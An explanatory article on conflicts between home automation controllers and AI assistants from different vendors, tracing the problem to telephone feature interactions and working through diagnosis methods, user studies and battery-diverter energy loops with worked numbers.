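# Unplanned interactions between household AI agents from different vendors

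## How one home comes to have several independent controllers

A home can contain a voice assistant, a heating controller, a burglar alarm, a battery and a car charger, each running software from a different company. Each can work correctly alone and still disturb the others, because they act on the same rooms, devices and power supply. Telephone engineers met this problem decades before the makers of household devices did, and research on this problem in homes started from their work.

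*Compatibility Issues between Services supporting Networked Appliances* (Kolberg, Magill and Wilson, 2003) describes a household that leaves for its summer holiday. The owner sets the burglar alarm and puts the climate controller on its most economical setting. The cheapest way to cool the empty house is to lower the blinds during the day and open the windows in the evening. When the climate controller lowers the blinds, a motion sensor registers the movement, the alarm goes off, and the police get a call. Neither product is faulty, since the climate controller saved energy and the alarm reported movement in an empty house. Homes like this were mostly a forecast in 2003. Today Apple's *Home Accessories* page presents opening blinds and adjusting the temperature as ordinary tasks to automate, with equipment from many makers.

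Any software that operates household devices is a controller, from a timer on a lamp to a language model that runs the whole house. An agent is a controller that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. A controller's vendor is the company that supplies it and decides how it behaves. Much household automation consists of rules of the form "when this happens, if this holds, do that". Google's help page on automations calls the three parts the starter, condition and action. In its example, at 11 pm, if someone is home, the rule turns off the lights and the television and changes the temperature to 68 °F (20 °C). The hour is the starter, the presence of a person is the condition, and the rest are actions. The temperature in this rule is a set point, a value that the heating controller then tries to hold.

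Temperature is also an environmental variable, a physical quantity through which devices affect each other without exchanging messages. In the holiday case, the blinds affected the alarm through movement, without sending it anything.

An interaction is any effect of one controller on the behaviour of another, and some are welcome. Kolberg and colleagues describe a case with the same two products in which the alarm company's software lowers the blinds to make the house look occupied. This keeps the rooms cooler, so the air conditioning never needs to start. An interaction becomes a conflict when it stops a controller from doing its job or the household from getting what it wants.

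### The layers of control

Kolberg and colleagues expected a typical home to use control software in three places at once: inside the appliance, in a gateway between the home and the internet, and on the computers of outside companies. They were right, though more companies now have software in each place.

The lowest layer of control is the device itself, which runs logic written by its manufacturer. The amount of logic ranges from almost none in a bedside lamp to a good deal in a washing machine. Many manufacturers also run a cloud service, with servers that send commands to the device over the internet. The household has an app, but the manufacturer decides what the servers do and can change it overnight.

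A hub connects devices from several makers inside the home. Home Assistant, an open-source hub, leaves most decisions to whoever sets it up, while commercial hubs come with more decisions already made. In September 2026 the electronics company Ugreen announced three hubs that run AI models in the home instead of the cloud, the largest priced at $20,000 (Miller, 2026, *Ugreen's new smart home ecosystem is built around local AI hubs*). The hubs are meant to control cameras, loudspeakers and other makers' compatible devices through one interface, and Ugreen plans to start shipping them in 2027 (Nicolas, 2026, *UGREEN HomeAgent*).

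Voice assistants add another controller, and the devices they command are usually made by other companies. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists Bosch, Whirlpool, iRobot, Yale Home and Pila Energy among the first brands to connect through a new toolkit. A Whirlpool machine connected this way takes instructions from both Whirlpool's software and Amazon's.

Energy managers are another kind of controller, and they decide when a battery charges or a heat pump runs. Some are devices in the house, and others are companies that the householder may know only from a contract. These companies are due to be called load controllers in British law. The UK government's *Electricity Act 1989 load control licence regulations 2026 consultation draft* applies the term to a firm that creates or changes a signal that adjusts the flow of electricity into or out of a household appliance,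 or controls the timing of that signal. At launch, the licences will cover private electric cars and their smart charge points, heating equipment and home batteries, according to the UK government's *SSES proposed class exemptions*. *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes sending the signals and signing up customers as separate roles that different firms can hold, although the responsible ministry expects many companies to take on both.

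A single heat pump can receive commands from its manufacturer, a hub, a voice assistant and a load controller. The household owns the heat pump but directly decides only the rules it has written itself.

### Assistants that plan and write automations

The assistant layer has become much more active since 2025, when Amazon launched its Alexa+ assistant in the United States. In an example from Amazon's July 2026 announcement, a customer mentions that a child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean but has a cold-wash label. Alexa+ looks through the 30 cycles of a connected washing machine and picks a cold-water enzyme cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin. Alexa+ acts as an agent here because the customer named a result and the software chose the steps.

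Assistants also write rules that keep running after the conversation ends. Alexa+ turns a spoken description into a saved routine with several actions, as Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+* explains, and it can suggest routines unprompted. Amazon reports that customers who upgrade set up twice as many routines as before. The figure comes from a page meant to attract device makers, but an increase is to be expected when people can describe a routine in a sentence instead of working through menus.

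Google began early access to its assistant, Gemini for Home, in October 2025. Its "Help me create" function can take just a goal, such as "Save energy while I'm away", and draft an automation for the user to review. 9to5Google quotes another request from the redesigned Google Home app, to make an empty house look occupied at night. A household could easily want both, but the first automation would tend to switch lamps off and the second would switch them on. Kolberg and colleagues used almost exactly this pair in 2003 as an example of conflicting goals. Google leaves the checking to users, telling them to review each part of an automation "to avoid potential errors and conflicts".

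The range of starters has also grown. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that since 2026 a user can describe an event in words and have Gemini start an automation when a camera detects it. A blind moving in front of a camera could now start an automation.

Even a single hub can have several agents. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (September 2025) describes how a user can assign a different language model to each voice device and have a model make decisions within an automation.

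### Where the problem comes from

Computer-controlled telephone switches, introduced in the 1960s, let telephone companies sell optional functions on top of the basic call. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, calls each of these functions a feature and defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence one another in determining the system's overall behavior. The industry mostly used the term for unwanted interactions, in which features that work properly on their own disrupt each other when combined.

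*Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) uses the standard example, which needs only one telephone. Call waiting lets a subscriber who is already talking hear a tone and take a second call. Call forwarding on busy sends that second call to another number. If a subscriber has paid for both and a call comes in while they are on the phone, the busy line triggers both functions. The switch can carry out only one, so the other fails to work as described.

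A single supplier can settle this by deciding which function takes priority. Cisco's *Feature Interactions* (2007), part of the manual for a telephone switch, shows call waiting and call forwarding attached to a single trigger point, T_BUSY, with a fixed table that puts call waiting first. The first extra caller waits, and the switch forwards the next one to another number if the first is still waiting. It also forwards a call when call waiting is impossible, for instance because the line is still ringing. The telephone company that buys the switch cannot change the order. Some subscribers would no doubt prefer the opposite, but the behaviour is predictable because Cisco knew about both functions when it wrote the table.

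*Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) considers eight common telephone features, which form 28 pairs. Twenty of the pairs had specified interactions, 37 in all. Engineers had already found and written down these cases, so the count measures how densely ordinary functions interact, not how often customers ran into trouble.

Forwarding produced a different kind of failure. If line A forwards to line B and line B forwards to line A, a call to either line cannot ring at either. This is a loop, in which each function's action triggers the other's. *Is Concurrent Call Forwarding Possible?* (Kantor and Varney, 1996) recounts that students liked to try it. In 1986 a new switch at the University of California, San Diego, handled two lines that forwarded to each other, but when A forwarded to B, B to C and C back to A, a call to A froze the entire switch. The university fixed this by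 allowing only one forwarding per call.

The more general fix, which Varney explained in 1993 as an engineer at AT&T, is a counter that travels with the call. Each switch that forwards the call adds to the count, and once the count passes a limit, usually ten, the caller hears a tone instead. The switches don't need a record of the call's path. A mobile telephone standard reproduced by iTecSpec uses the same method with a limit of five.

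Forwarding loops can form without anyone intending them. Zave describes an office worker, Alice, who signs up for a new mobility service. Her office number now forwards calls to the service, which forwards each call to wherever Alice is. When she is in her office, the service forwards the call to her office number, which sends it back to the service.

### Why the functions first meet at the customer's

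Calder and colleagues point out that different developers usually build features at different times and test them in isolation. When one company ran the network, it could at least collect the results. Griffeth notes that Bellcore, the research company of the regional American telephone companies, specified the interactions among features that predated the break-up of AT&T, and that switch makers specified those within their own products. Once suppliers competed, no single company had all the descriptions. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, therefore called feature interaction a major roadblock to introducing new features quickly in a market with many suppliers.

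The companies that make household products are independent, and Kolberg and colleagues observe that they may not even know of one another. Their services "meet" for the first time in the network, which here means in somebody's house. The number of combinations a vendor would have to test in advance grows much faster than the number of products. Eight functions make 28 pairs and thirty make 435, not counting groups of three or different settings. Both Stirling papers conclude that neither inspection by hand nor simple testing can keep up.

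Automations that assistants write on request make this worse. Lennox and Schulzrinne (2000), in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, warned that once customers can program their own services, nobody can list all the services that might exist. An assistant may write an automation that exists in only one home, so no laboratory could have tested it beforehand with that family's alarm.

Kolberg and colleagues separate conflicts within one vendor's service from conflicts between services. A security product may watch for movement and also draw the curtains at random to suggest that somebody is home, and so set off its own alarm. A climate product may run the air conditioning with the windows open. The vendor can find these conflicts within a service by testing, because it has all the parts. A conflict between one vendor's blinds and another's burglar alarm is a conflict between services.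 Neither vendor has the other's product to test with, so the two are first tested together when the family is on holiday.

A company can compare two automations only if it has the text of both. If Google's assistant wrote both the energy-saving automation and the one that makes the house look lived in, Google could compare them. If the family asked Amazon's assistant for one of them instead, neither company would have both texts.

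The 2003 paper predicted that loops, and opposite responses to the same temperature reading, would occur mostly inside a single service, because one service would manage the climate and another security. It allowed an exception for households with two climate controllers. That exception now describes a fairly ordinary home, where a manufacturer's cloud, a hub, an assistant and a load controller can all command the heating. The paper was also optimistic in saying that a known conflict is generally easy to fix. Cisco could fix the busy line by editing its own table, but fixing the conflict between the blinds and the alarm requires persuading one of two unrelated companies to change a product that works.

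### What a home has that a telephone network lacks

Methods for catching feature interactions in the telephone network could run during a call and stop when it ended. Control of a home device has no such clear end. A security controller switches on a lamp at dusk and appears to have finished, although its plan requires the lamp to stay on. An hour later, an energy controller turns the lamp off. It had received no message that the lamp had to stay on, and it would have received none when that requirement ended.

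The other difference is that household devices affect each other through the air, the light and the wiring as well as through messages. Telephone features affect each other through messages, which a switch can read, count or block. In a house, a heater warms the room where another vendor's thermometer hangs, and a lamp brightens the room where another vendor's light sensor controls the blinds. When a car charger starts, it raises the current on the household's main cable, and a battery controller that measures that current may respond. The counter that stopped the forwarding loops worked because every forwarded call carried it from switch to switch. Warm air can't carry a counter, so two climate controllers can keep triggering each other all night without sending any messages over the network.

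## Recognising a conflict and tracing its cause

To a household, a conflict looks like a malfunctioning device, such as a lamp that won't stay off, a window that keeps moving, or a camera that has no recording of a night the owner needs to review. Most owners start by trying to fix the device itself. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people with at least four smart devices at home, which obtained 43 valid responses. Half of the respondents had restarted a device when something went wrong, 36% had restarted or renewed its internet connection, and only 12% had contacted technical support.

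Restarting makes sense for a lost connection, the problem respondents reported most often. It doesn't resolve a conflict, because every device involved is already working as programmed. A restart can make a conflict appear resolved, since the lamp will work normally until both controllers next try to control it.

### Four types of interaction

Kolberg and colleagues sorted household interactions into four types, adapting a classification from telephone research. They worked from examples and did not claim the list was complete. It is still useful for diagnosing problems in a home, because each type has its own sign.

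**Two controllers command one device.** The 2003 paper calls this a multiple action interaction. In one of its examples, the alarm company's software needs the video recorder for the security camera while the entertainment software is using it to record a television programme. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives a more dangerous case, in which a scheduled rule turns an oven on while a temperature-safety rule signals it to shut off. The two commands can also come hours apart, as when an energy controller turns off a lamp that a security controller switched on at dusk and still needs lit. The sign of this conflict is a device that changes state and then changes back, or one whose actual state differs from what an app shows. Kolberg and colleagues regarded all their examples of this type as harmful, because each either defeats at least one controller or leaves the appliance in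 an undefined state.

**One event triggers opposed actions.** On a hot afternoon, one vendor's air conditioner starts and another vendor's window opens, both because the room has reached 26 °C. This is a shared trigger interaction. Each device carries out its own controller's command, so both apps report success. The signs are that two devices act at nearly the same moment and the room doesn't get cooler, though a household may first notice the problem on its electricity bill. Kolberg and colleagues warn that the network traffic may look normal, in which case the problem can be detected only by its effect on the room.

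**One controller's action triggers another controller.** The blinds setting off the burglar alarm is an example of a sequential action interaction, and Marghalani and colleagues describe a longer chain. One rule runs a robot vacuum on a schedule, a second marks somebody as present whenever the motion sensor in the entrance hall detects movement, and a third unlocks the front door in the daytime when somebody is present. When the vacuum drives through the hall of an empty flat, the front door unlocks. The sign of this kind of conflict is a device that acts when nobody asked it to, usually at a similar interval after another device has acted.

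Many chains of this kind are welcome, and much deliberate automation consists of them. Kolberg and colleagues thought that unwanted chains, except for loops, would disappoint the user but not damage the appliances or services involved. The vacuum and the lock are indeed undamaged, but the outcome is still bad for the owner of the flat.

**One controller prevents another's trigger.** In this case, called a missed trigger interaction, an expected action doesn't happen. Kolberg and colleagues found only harmless examples, such as lowered blinds making air conditioning unnecessary, and left the type out of the rest of their paper. They allowed for one exception, a service that could disable an appliance completely, stopping it from sending messages.

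Marghalani and colleagues describe a case in which an energy-saving rule turns off a smart plug in the living room at night, and a surveillance rule turns on a security camera when the household is away. The camera is powered through the plug. Once the plug is off, the surveillance rule can't turn on the camera, and any other rule that depends on the camera detecting movement won't run either. Neither rule mentions the device the other controls. The only sign of the conflict is that nothing happens, so the family may not discover it until they look for a recording and find none.

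Marghalani and colleagues instead classify conflicts by where the connection lies. Some are direct contradictions, in which both rules name the same device and a careful reader could spot the clash. Others run through an environmental variable such as temperature or light. The rest depend on the home's physical arrangement, including which plug powers which camera and which sensor the vacuum passes. The vacuum and camera cases therefore fall into the same class, although one is an unwanted trigger and the other a missing one. The 2003 types help identify the symptom, while the newer classes help the investigator decide whether to check the rules, the environmental readings or the physical setup.

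### A loop worked through with numbers

Loops, a special case of one controller triggering another, are the only kind of chain that Kolberg and colleagues thought could do damage. In an example from Marghalani and colleagues, a heater warms a room until a motorised window opens, and the open window cools the room until the heater comes back on.

Suppose the heater starts when the room falls below 20 °C and stops at 23 °C. Another vendor's window controller opens the window at 22 °C and closes it at 19 °C. With the window shut, the heater warms the room by 1 °C every ten minutes. An open window alone cools it by 2 °C in the same time, so with the heater on and the window open, the room cools by 1 °C every ten minutes. The example ignores heat that escapes through the walls. At six in the morning, the room has just fallen below 20 °C.

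| Time | Room | Event | Heater | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 20 °C | Heater starts | On | Shut |
| 06:20 | 22 °C | Window opens | On | Open |
| 06:50 | 19 °C | Window closes | On | Shut |
| 07:20 | 22 °C | Window opens | On | Open |
| 07:50 | 19 °C | Window closes | On | Shut |

The window always opens at 22 °C, so the room never reaches 23 °C and the heater never stops. From 06:20 the pattern repeats every hour, so the window moves 48 times a day. A 1.5 kW heater would use 36 kWh a day, and much of that heat would escape through the open window.

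Let *h* be the rate at which the heater warms the closed room and *w* the rate at which the open window cools it. If *w* is greater than *h*, the room cools from 22 °C to 19 °C even with the heater running, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each cycle lasts 3/*h* + 3/(*w* − *h*). In the example, *h* is 0.1 °C per minute and *w* is 0.2 °C per minute, so each cycle lasts 30 + 30 = 60 minutes. A larger window would shorten each cycle but not stop it from repeating.

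A small window produces a different failure. If *w* is less than *h*, the room keeps warming after the window opens, and the heater stops at 23 °C. The room then cools to 20 °C, where the heater starts again and warms it before it can reach 19 °C, the temperature at which the window would close. As a result, the window stays open all winter while the heater switches on and off normally.

Stopping the heater at 21 °C breaks the original loop, because the heater can no longer warm the room to 22 °C and cause the window to open. If sunshine warms the room to 22 °C, the window still opens, the room cools, and the heater starts just below 20 °C with the window open. At the rates in the example, the two devices work against each other for ten minutes, until the room reaches 19 °C and the window closes. The heater then warms the room to 21 °C and stops.

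The small window needs one more change because, after a sunny spell has opened it, a heater that works between 20 °C and 21 °C will keep the room too warm for it to close. Setting the window to close at 21 °C solves this for either size of window, because the window then shuts before the heater starts.

In 2003, Kolberg and colleagues predicted that loops would arise mostly within a single service. In such a loop, two different values of the same variable trigger different actions, and they made the prediction because they assumed that one service would manage that variable. Their example is a climate service whose heating and cooling components keep switching each other on. The heater and window form the same kind of loop, but two vendors chose the temperatures that trigger them, and each choice is reasonable for a product that works alone.

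A loop can also pass through two variables, so it can form even when each vendor controls a different one. A window that opens to cool a room may let in damp air. Another vendor's dehumidifier responds to the damp, and the heat it gives off helps to keep the window open. This loop forms even though the assumption of 2003 holds, since one product controls temperature and the other humidity.

### Tracing the cause

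People who rely on a central app or a voice assistant tend to begin there when something fails. The eight owners Zaidi and colleagues interviewed often checked first whether the central app had sent the command, then opened the manufacturer's app, and finally went to the device. This is a good way to find a lost command. In a conflict, though, the commands usually arrive, and the one causing the trouble may come from a controller the owner has forgotten, so the search has to begin with a wider list of controllers.

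Tracing a conflict involves listing every controller with access to the device. For a heat pump, that includes its built-in schedule, any routines saved in a voice assistant, and the outside companies that can command it. Matter, a device standard that the large platforms share, lets several platforms control the same device at once, so even a light switch can have several controllers. Other people's phones belong on the list too. One interviewee had created routines in device maker Tapo's app that their wife could not change. Someone who checks only their own account can miss a rule that runs every night.

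The list should also show the route each controller uses. If an assistant reaches a lamp through a hub, switching off the hub stops both from controlling the lamp, and someone may blame the hub for something the assistant did.

The next step is to align the logs by copying the entries from each app into one table with a single clock. The times may not agree at first, since one log may record when a device acted and another when a remote server received the report. To measure the difference, the owner can press a button on the device at a known time and compare the entries. If one log records the press at 18:00:02 and the other at 18:00:41, the owner can correct for the 39-second difference. The owner can then check the order of events and whether the same interval between them keeps recurring.

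An owner did a simple version of this in *White Series Dimmer, multi-Admin*, a discussion on the forum of the switch maker Inovelli. The owner had connected a dimmer to an Apple TV and shared it with Home Assistant through Matter. Two lamps in the same room sometimes went off and came straight back on. The owner moved all the button automations to Home Assistant, which helped for a while, but then the automations began to run apparently at random. One morning, three unexplained button events appeared around the times the dimmer had become unavailable. The owner concluded that the dimmer was losing and regaining its connection, and attributed this to the combination of two platforms and some networking software running on the Apple TV.

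That is one person's diagnosis, and nobody in the thread confirmed it. The comparison was still useful because it moved suspicion from the automations to the connection, which rewriting rules would not have fixed. Another user advised keeping all automations for a device on one platform. This makes sense when two controllers command the same device, but it would not stop a vacuum from setting off a motion sensor.

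The owner can trace the cause by disabling one controller at a time. Each controller has to stay off until the same conditions return, which takes an hour for the heater and window and a whole night for the camera. If the trouble stops, the owner should switch the controller back on and see whether the trouble returns, because something else, such as a mild evening, can also end a heating loop.

If pausing a controller stops a conflict, that controller is involved but not necessarily at fault. For example, pausing either the heater's controller or the window's ends the loop between them. Pausing the energy controller leaves the disputed lamp on and pausing the security controller leaves it off, and family members may disagree about which outcome solves the problem. The cause is clearer for the camera, which comes back only when the energy-saving rule is paused.

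Sometimes pausing one controller makes no difference because another does the same thing. A hub and a voice assistant may both have a rule that turns off the lights at eleven, for example, so the lights still go off when either one is paused. In that case it is better to pause everything that can safely be paused and bring the controllers back one by one. Smoke alarms and frost protection should stay on throughout, as should the burglar alarm when the house is empty.

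Deleting an app from a phone doesn't stop the vendor's servers from sending commands, and a load controller may act under a contract that the household cannot suspend for an evening. With eight controllers and a fault that appears once a night, testing them one at a time takes eight nights, so it helps to shorten the list with the logs first.

If a pause shows that two controllers are involved but their rules have nothing in common, the connection is probably physical, through the room or the wiring. In *Considering Side Effects in Service Interactions in Home Automation*, Wilson, Kolberg and Magill give the example of a climate controller whose fan sets off an armed burglar alarm. Monitoring the network messages cannot establish this connection.

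Wilson and colleagues separate a device's main effect from its side effects. An air conditioner cools a room and also dries the air. A window changes the temperature and also produces movement as it opens. They treat a television's light and sound as two main effects. An owner can do the same by listing everything each device changes in the room and comparing the list with what the nearby sensors measure. The vacuum's entry would include movement in the hall, which would make its link to the front door easier to see. Marghalani and colleagues put such links into a graph that a language model can use to look for conflicts before the rules run.

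The same sheet of paper should list what each device needs to work: power, a network connection and, for some sensors, a clear view. Following the camera's cable to the living-room plug takes a minute and reveals a dependency that reading the two rules would not have shown. The sheet should also note any plug that supplies the router or the hub, and the main cable that a battery shares with a car charger.

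### What separate logs hide

One vendor's log may not be enough to reveal a conflict, as the heater and window show. The heater came on at 06:00 and stayed on, so a log of its changes would have a single entry, which would look normal on a cold day. The window's log would show it opening or closing every half hour, each time at the correct temperature. Someone who read only that log would probably suspect a faulty thermometer. Comparing both logs with the temperature readings reveals that the room is cooling while the heater is on.

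A controller's log usually contains only the cause that the controller could detect. If a window opens because the room reached 22 °C, the window's vendor cannot tell from the log whether another device or the sun warmed the room. Similarly, an app may record that a lamp turned off but not which of four platforms sent the command.

Missing events are even harder to trace. A camera without power logs nothing when a burglar passes. If a log contains only the rules that ran, it won't show a rule whose trigger never came, so the owner has to notice that an entry is missing. The owner can compare the log from a night when something went wrong with one from a normal night and look for missing entries.

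Even when a device's history is available, it is not always where people look for it. An interviewee told Zaidi and colleagues that the thermostat's history was visible in the Nest app but not in Google Home, although Google owns both. The paper also discusses a robot vacuum that stops halfway through a job. The manufacturer's app shows the exact error code, but a central assistant may report only that the device is not responding. Central apps are convenient for running a house, but the details needed to trace a fault are more often in the manufacturers' apps, each of which has a different login.

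### How well people understand these interactions

All of this assumes that someone can read a few rules and predict their combined effect. Research suggests that most people, including the equipment's owners, find this difficult.

In *Locked or Not?*, a 2017 study, Lana Yarosh and Pamela Zave asked people to predict the state of a smart door lock. Four features controlled the lock, and three rules settled what happened when the features disagreed. Yarosh's summary, *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, takes its title from a question about whether the door is locked when a driver has come home with a car full of groceries and is still carrying them in five minutes later. Nobody got all 15 questions right, and the person who came closest was a lawyer. People expected the lock to err on the side of staying locked, even where an unlocked door would have been more convenient,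 so they could believe a door was locked when it wasn't.

Part of the difficulty is the difference between an event, which happens in an instant, and a state, which lasts. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, give the example of Bob, who has one rule that locks his door at 7 pm and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. If Bob gets home at 8 pm, he may believe that the first rule will lock the door behind him. It won't, because it runs only at 7 pm. Confusion about events is common among non-programmers, according to Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*.

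In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of reasoning online with 153 people. They identified ten classes of bug, related to control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. Each participant saw a series of ready-made rules that all used the same way of expressing time, and half of the rules contained a bug. Most classes of bug made it harder for participants to predict correctly what a rule would do.

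McCall and colleagues looked at interactions between rules more directly, in a survey of 447 smart-home users. In one part, participants read the definition of a troublesome pattern, saw an example, and then had to pick which of four sets of rules contained it. Guessing would give 25%. For rules that might run at the same time and have opposite effects, 51% chose correctly. For chains, in which one rule may trigger another, only 37% did, although 58% of participants had called the pattern easy or very easy to understand. Chains matter a great deal in a house with many vendors, and they connected the blinds to the alarm and the vacuum to the front door.

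Loops seemed much easier to spot, at 81%. But when the researchers repeated the task with new sets of rules, the figure dropped to 47%, while the result for opposite effects barely changed. The 81% may reflect the first set of examples more than people's ability to spot loops. Prior experience with automation made little difference on most tasks. Not everyone objected to the patterns, and only 31% said they would always want to avoid loops, perhaps because a short description doesn't convey how a loop can raise a heating bill.

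Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, studied how people correct faulty home automation rules. Thirty participants spent a total of 84 hours with a three-dimensional simulation of a home that contained 162 devices. Each had five tasks, with rules that were nearly right but sometimes misfired, for instance by opening a shade while people were asleep. Participants experienced the fault in the simulation and then tried to correct the rules. Ten worked without help, ten used one debugging tool, and ten used another.

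In four of the five tasks, no more than two of the ten unaided participants produced a completely correct repair. Five did so in the easiest task, which only required changing a time. The researchers identified 16 kinds of obstacle across the process, from noticing the fault to checking the repair. The most common in the unaided group was misunderstanding what the parts of a rule mean. It occurred in 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, and all 21 failed.

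In seven unaided sessions, people assumed that rules were connected when they were not, and none of the repairs in those sessions was fully correct. Some believed that a rule closing the blind at 10 pm would prevent another rule from opening it later in the night. Others thought that rules run in the order in which they appear on the screen. Participants also thought that motion detectors could tell whether somebody was present. The person who wrote the rule that unlocked the door for the vacuum had made the same mistake.

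One of the tools showed a timeline of the house and let people click on an event that should not have happened, or on a moment when something should have happened but didn't. Software then proposed changes to the rules. People using this tool did significantly better than the unaided group in three of the five tasks, though their sessions took about eleven minutes on average instead of five. The other tool looked for moments when somebody had reversed an automation by hand, such as turning off a lamp that had just come on. It brought a significant improvement in only one task. In two of the others, the occupants were asleep or not there when the fault occurred, so there were no corrections for the software to find. It would have the same problem with conflicts in an empty house.

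Even with the tools, participants still needed to understand what a repair would do. In 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, participants rejected every correct repair the software offered. One of them thought a change that would have kept a blind closed would do the opposite, so she turned it down.

Smaller studies support this finding. Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, gave 15 people a tool that warned of possible problems and simulated the rules step by step, and found that it helped them identify and understand faults. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) examined 190 discussions among Home Assistant users and concluded that they lacked both the necessary knowledge and good tools. People who post on a forum already have a problem, so the study can't show how many users never run into one. But even these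 users struggled, although Home Assistant tends to attract people who enjoy setting up home automations.

Another part of the survey by McCall and colleagues suggests that more information does not always help people fix a fault. Participants had to add a missing rule in two scenarios, one involving temperature and the other a window. When they knew only that a rule was missing, 62% succeeded in the temperature scenario and 19% in the window scenario. When they were also told the state of the home at the moment of failure, the figures rose to 73% and 50%. With a full account of the events leading up to the failure, they were 57% and 20%, no better than when participants knew only that a rule was missing. This is a reason for a household whose window opens or closes unexpectedly to note the temperature and what was switched on at the time before reading through a month of log entries.

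Zhang and colleagues could give their tools the complete history of the simulated house and permission to change any rule in it, so their participants had an advantage that many households lack. If a home's heater and window come from different vendors, someone first has to combine the histories from two apps, and a repair involving both products may require changes in each.

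## Sharing solar power, stored energy and the main fuse

The best-documented conflicts in the home involve energy equipment. Batteries, car chargers and solar panels handle enough power to noticeably change an electricity bill, so owners investigate when something looks wrong, and several manufacturers publish instructions for households whose products interfere with each other. These devices also affect each other through electricity, which is easier to measure than warm air.

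Home energy devices usually measure power with a current clamp, a sensor that closes around a cable and shows how much power flows through it, and often in which direction. A home battery normally has a clamp on the main cable between the house and the grid. Its controller is designed to keep the reading near zero by discharging the battery when the house draws power from the grid and charging it when surplus solar power starts to flow out. Another vendor's car charger or water heater may have its own clamp on the same cable and respond to the same reading.

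### A battery that empties into a car

Charging a car overnight can drain the home battery, even when the household meant to use grid power. *How to Use zappi with Tesla Powerwall Battery*, a guide from myenergi, which makes the Zappi car charger, explains that the battery's controller covers any shortfall between solar production and demand. The controller cannot distinguish a car charger from a kettle because it measures only total power.

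The owner bought the battery for uses like boiling a kettle, which takes a fraction of a kilowatt-hour. But the guide gives a full charge for a car as 40 to 80 kWh and the battery's capacity as 13.5 kWh, so a full battery supplies only 17% to 34% of a full charge.

Tesla's British data sheet for the Powerwall 2 lists a maximum continuous output of 3.68 or 5 kW. A full 13.5 kWh battery therefore lasts 2 hours 42 minutes at 5 kW, or about 3 hours 40 minutes at 3.68 kW. A typical 7.4 kW home car charger draws more than either limit, so the battery runs at maximum output until it is empty and the grid supplies the rest. If the car starts charging at midnight, the 5 kW battery is empty before 3 a.m. The household has then used its stored energy while grid power was cheap, and has to buy electricity for breakfast at the daytime price.

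The charger maker Hypervolt describes the same fault in *Preventing Unwanted Battery Drain* and adds that a battery may discharge into the car even on a sunny day, for instance when charging starts before solar production has picked up.

The fault can also involve a third company. In *How to arrange consumer unit to ignore car charger load*, a homeowner who posts as Tequila reports that the battery discharges whenever the energy supplier Octopus starts the household's Zappi car charger. Octopus chooses a time that suits the grid, and the battery supplies the charger as it would any other load in the house. Because the owner does not choose the time, a timer on the battery would not reliably prevent the problem.

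### A water heater that drains a battery

A solar diverter sends surplus solar power to a water heater instead of the grid. Its controller turns the heater up until the clamp shows no power leaving the house. A battery and a diverter both regulate the flow to and from the grid, and myenergi, which also makes a diverter called the Eddi, warns that they "can fight each other".

Suppose the battery is set to export 50 W, a small margin that keeps the house from accidentally buying power, while the diverter is set to keep exports at zero. It is evening and the panels produce nothing. The battery supplies the house and exports an extra 50 W. The diverter detects the export and turns the water heater up by 50 W. Exports fall to zero, so the battery raises its output by 50 W, and the diverter turns the heater up again. Each round adds 50 W to the battery's output and the heater's consumption. After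 60 rounds, a 3 kW heater is running at full power on stored energy.

The climb stops only when one of the devices reaches its limit. Until then, the main clamp never shows more than 50 W of export, so the reading looks excellent even though the battery is draining.

Let *b* be the export that the battery aims for and *d* the export that the diverter leaves. Each round changes the power of both devices by *b* − *d*. In the example, each device's power increases by 50 − 0 = 50 W per round. The devices cannot settle because they have different targets for the same reading.

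myenergi's remedy is a setting called the export margin, which raises *d*. In its guides for particular batteries, the company recommends 150 W. The diverter then starts only when more than 150 W is leaving the house, and leaves 150 W flowing out while it runs. In the evening example the export is 50 W, so the heater stays off.

The margin also works when the heater is already on, because *b* − *d* is now 50 − 150 = −100 W, so the heater's power falls by 100 W each round instead of rising. On a sunny day with 1,000 W of surplus, the diverter might first take 850 W. That leaves 150 W of export, 100 W above the battery's target, so the battery charges at 100 W. The diverter turns the heater down by 100 W to restore its margin, and the battery takes that power too. After nine rounds the heater is off and the battery is charging at 950 W. myenergi's *How to Use zappi with AlphaESS Battery* similarly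 describes the margin as a small buffer of surplus that the battery can absorb first. Once the battery is full, the heater can use all the surplus except 150 W, which goes to the grid.

A more recent guide, myenergi's *Hybrid solar and battery setup*, tells owners to start with a 50 W margin and adds that some systems need 100 or 150 W. Some systems probably need more because a 50 W margin makes *b* and *d* equal if the battery also aims for 50 W, and a small difference between the two clamps' readings could then start the climb again. The margin has to be larger than the battery's own target plus any measuring error.

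myenergi's devices have another setting, the export threshold, which is easy to confuse with the margin. myenergi explains that with a threshold of 200 W, the device waits until 200 W is leaving the house and then uses all of it. The company recommends both settings for homes with batteries. But a threshold alone leaves *d* at zero once the heater is on, so it should make the climb start less often without stopping it.

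A battery and a diverter can share surplus power poorly even when their targets are equal. The installer Veep Energy points out in *Prevent my MyEnergi Device to drain my Solar Battery* that a battery takes a couple of seconds to respond to surplus power. A diverter that reacts faster takes the surplus first and the reading returns to zero, so the battery has no surplus to respond to.

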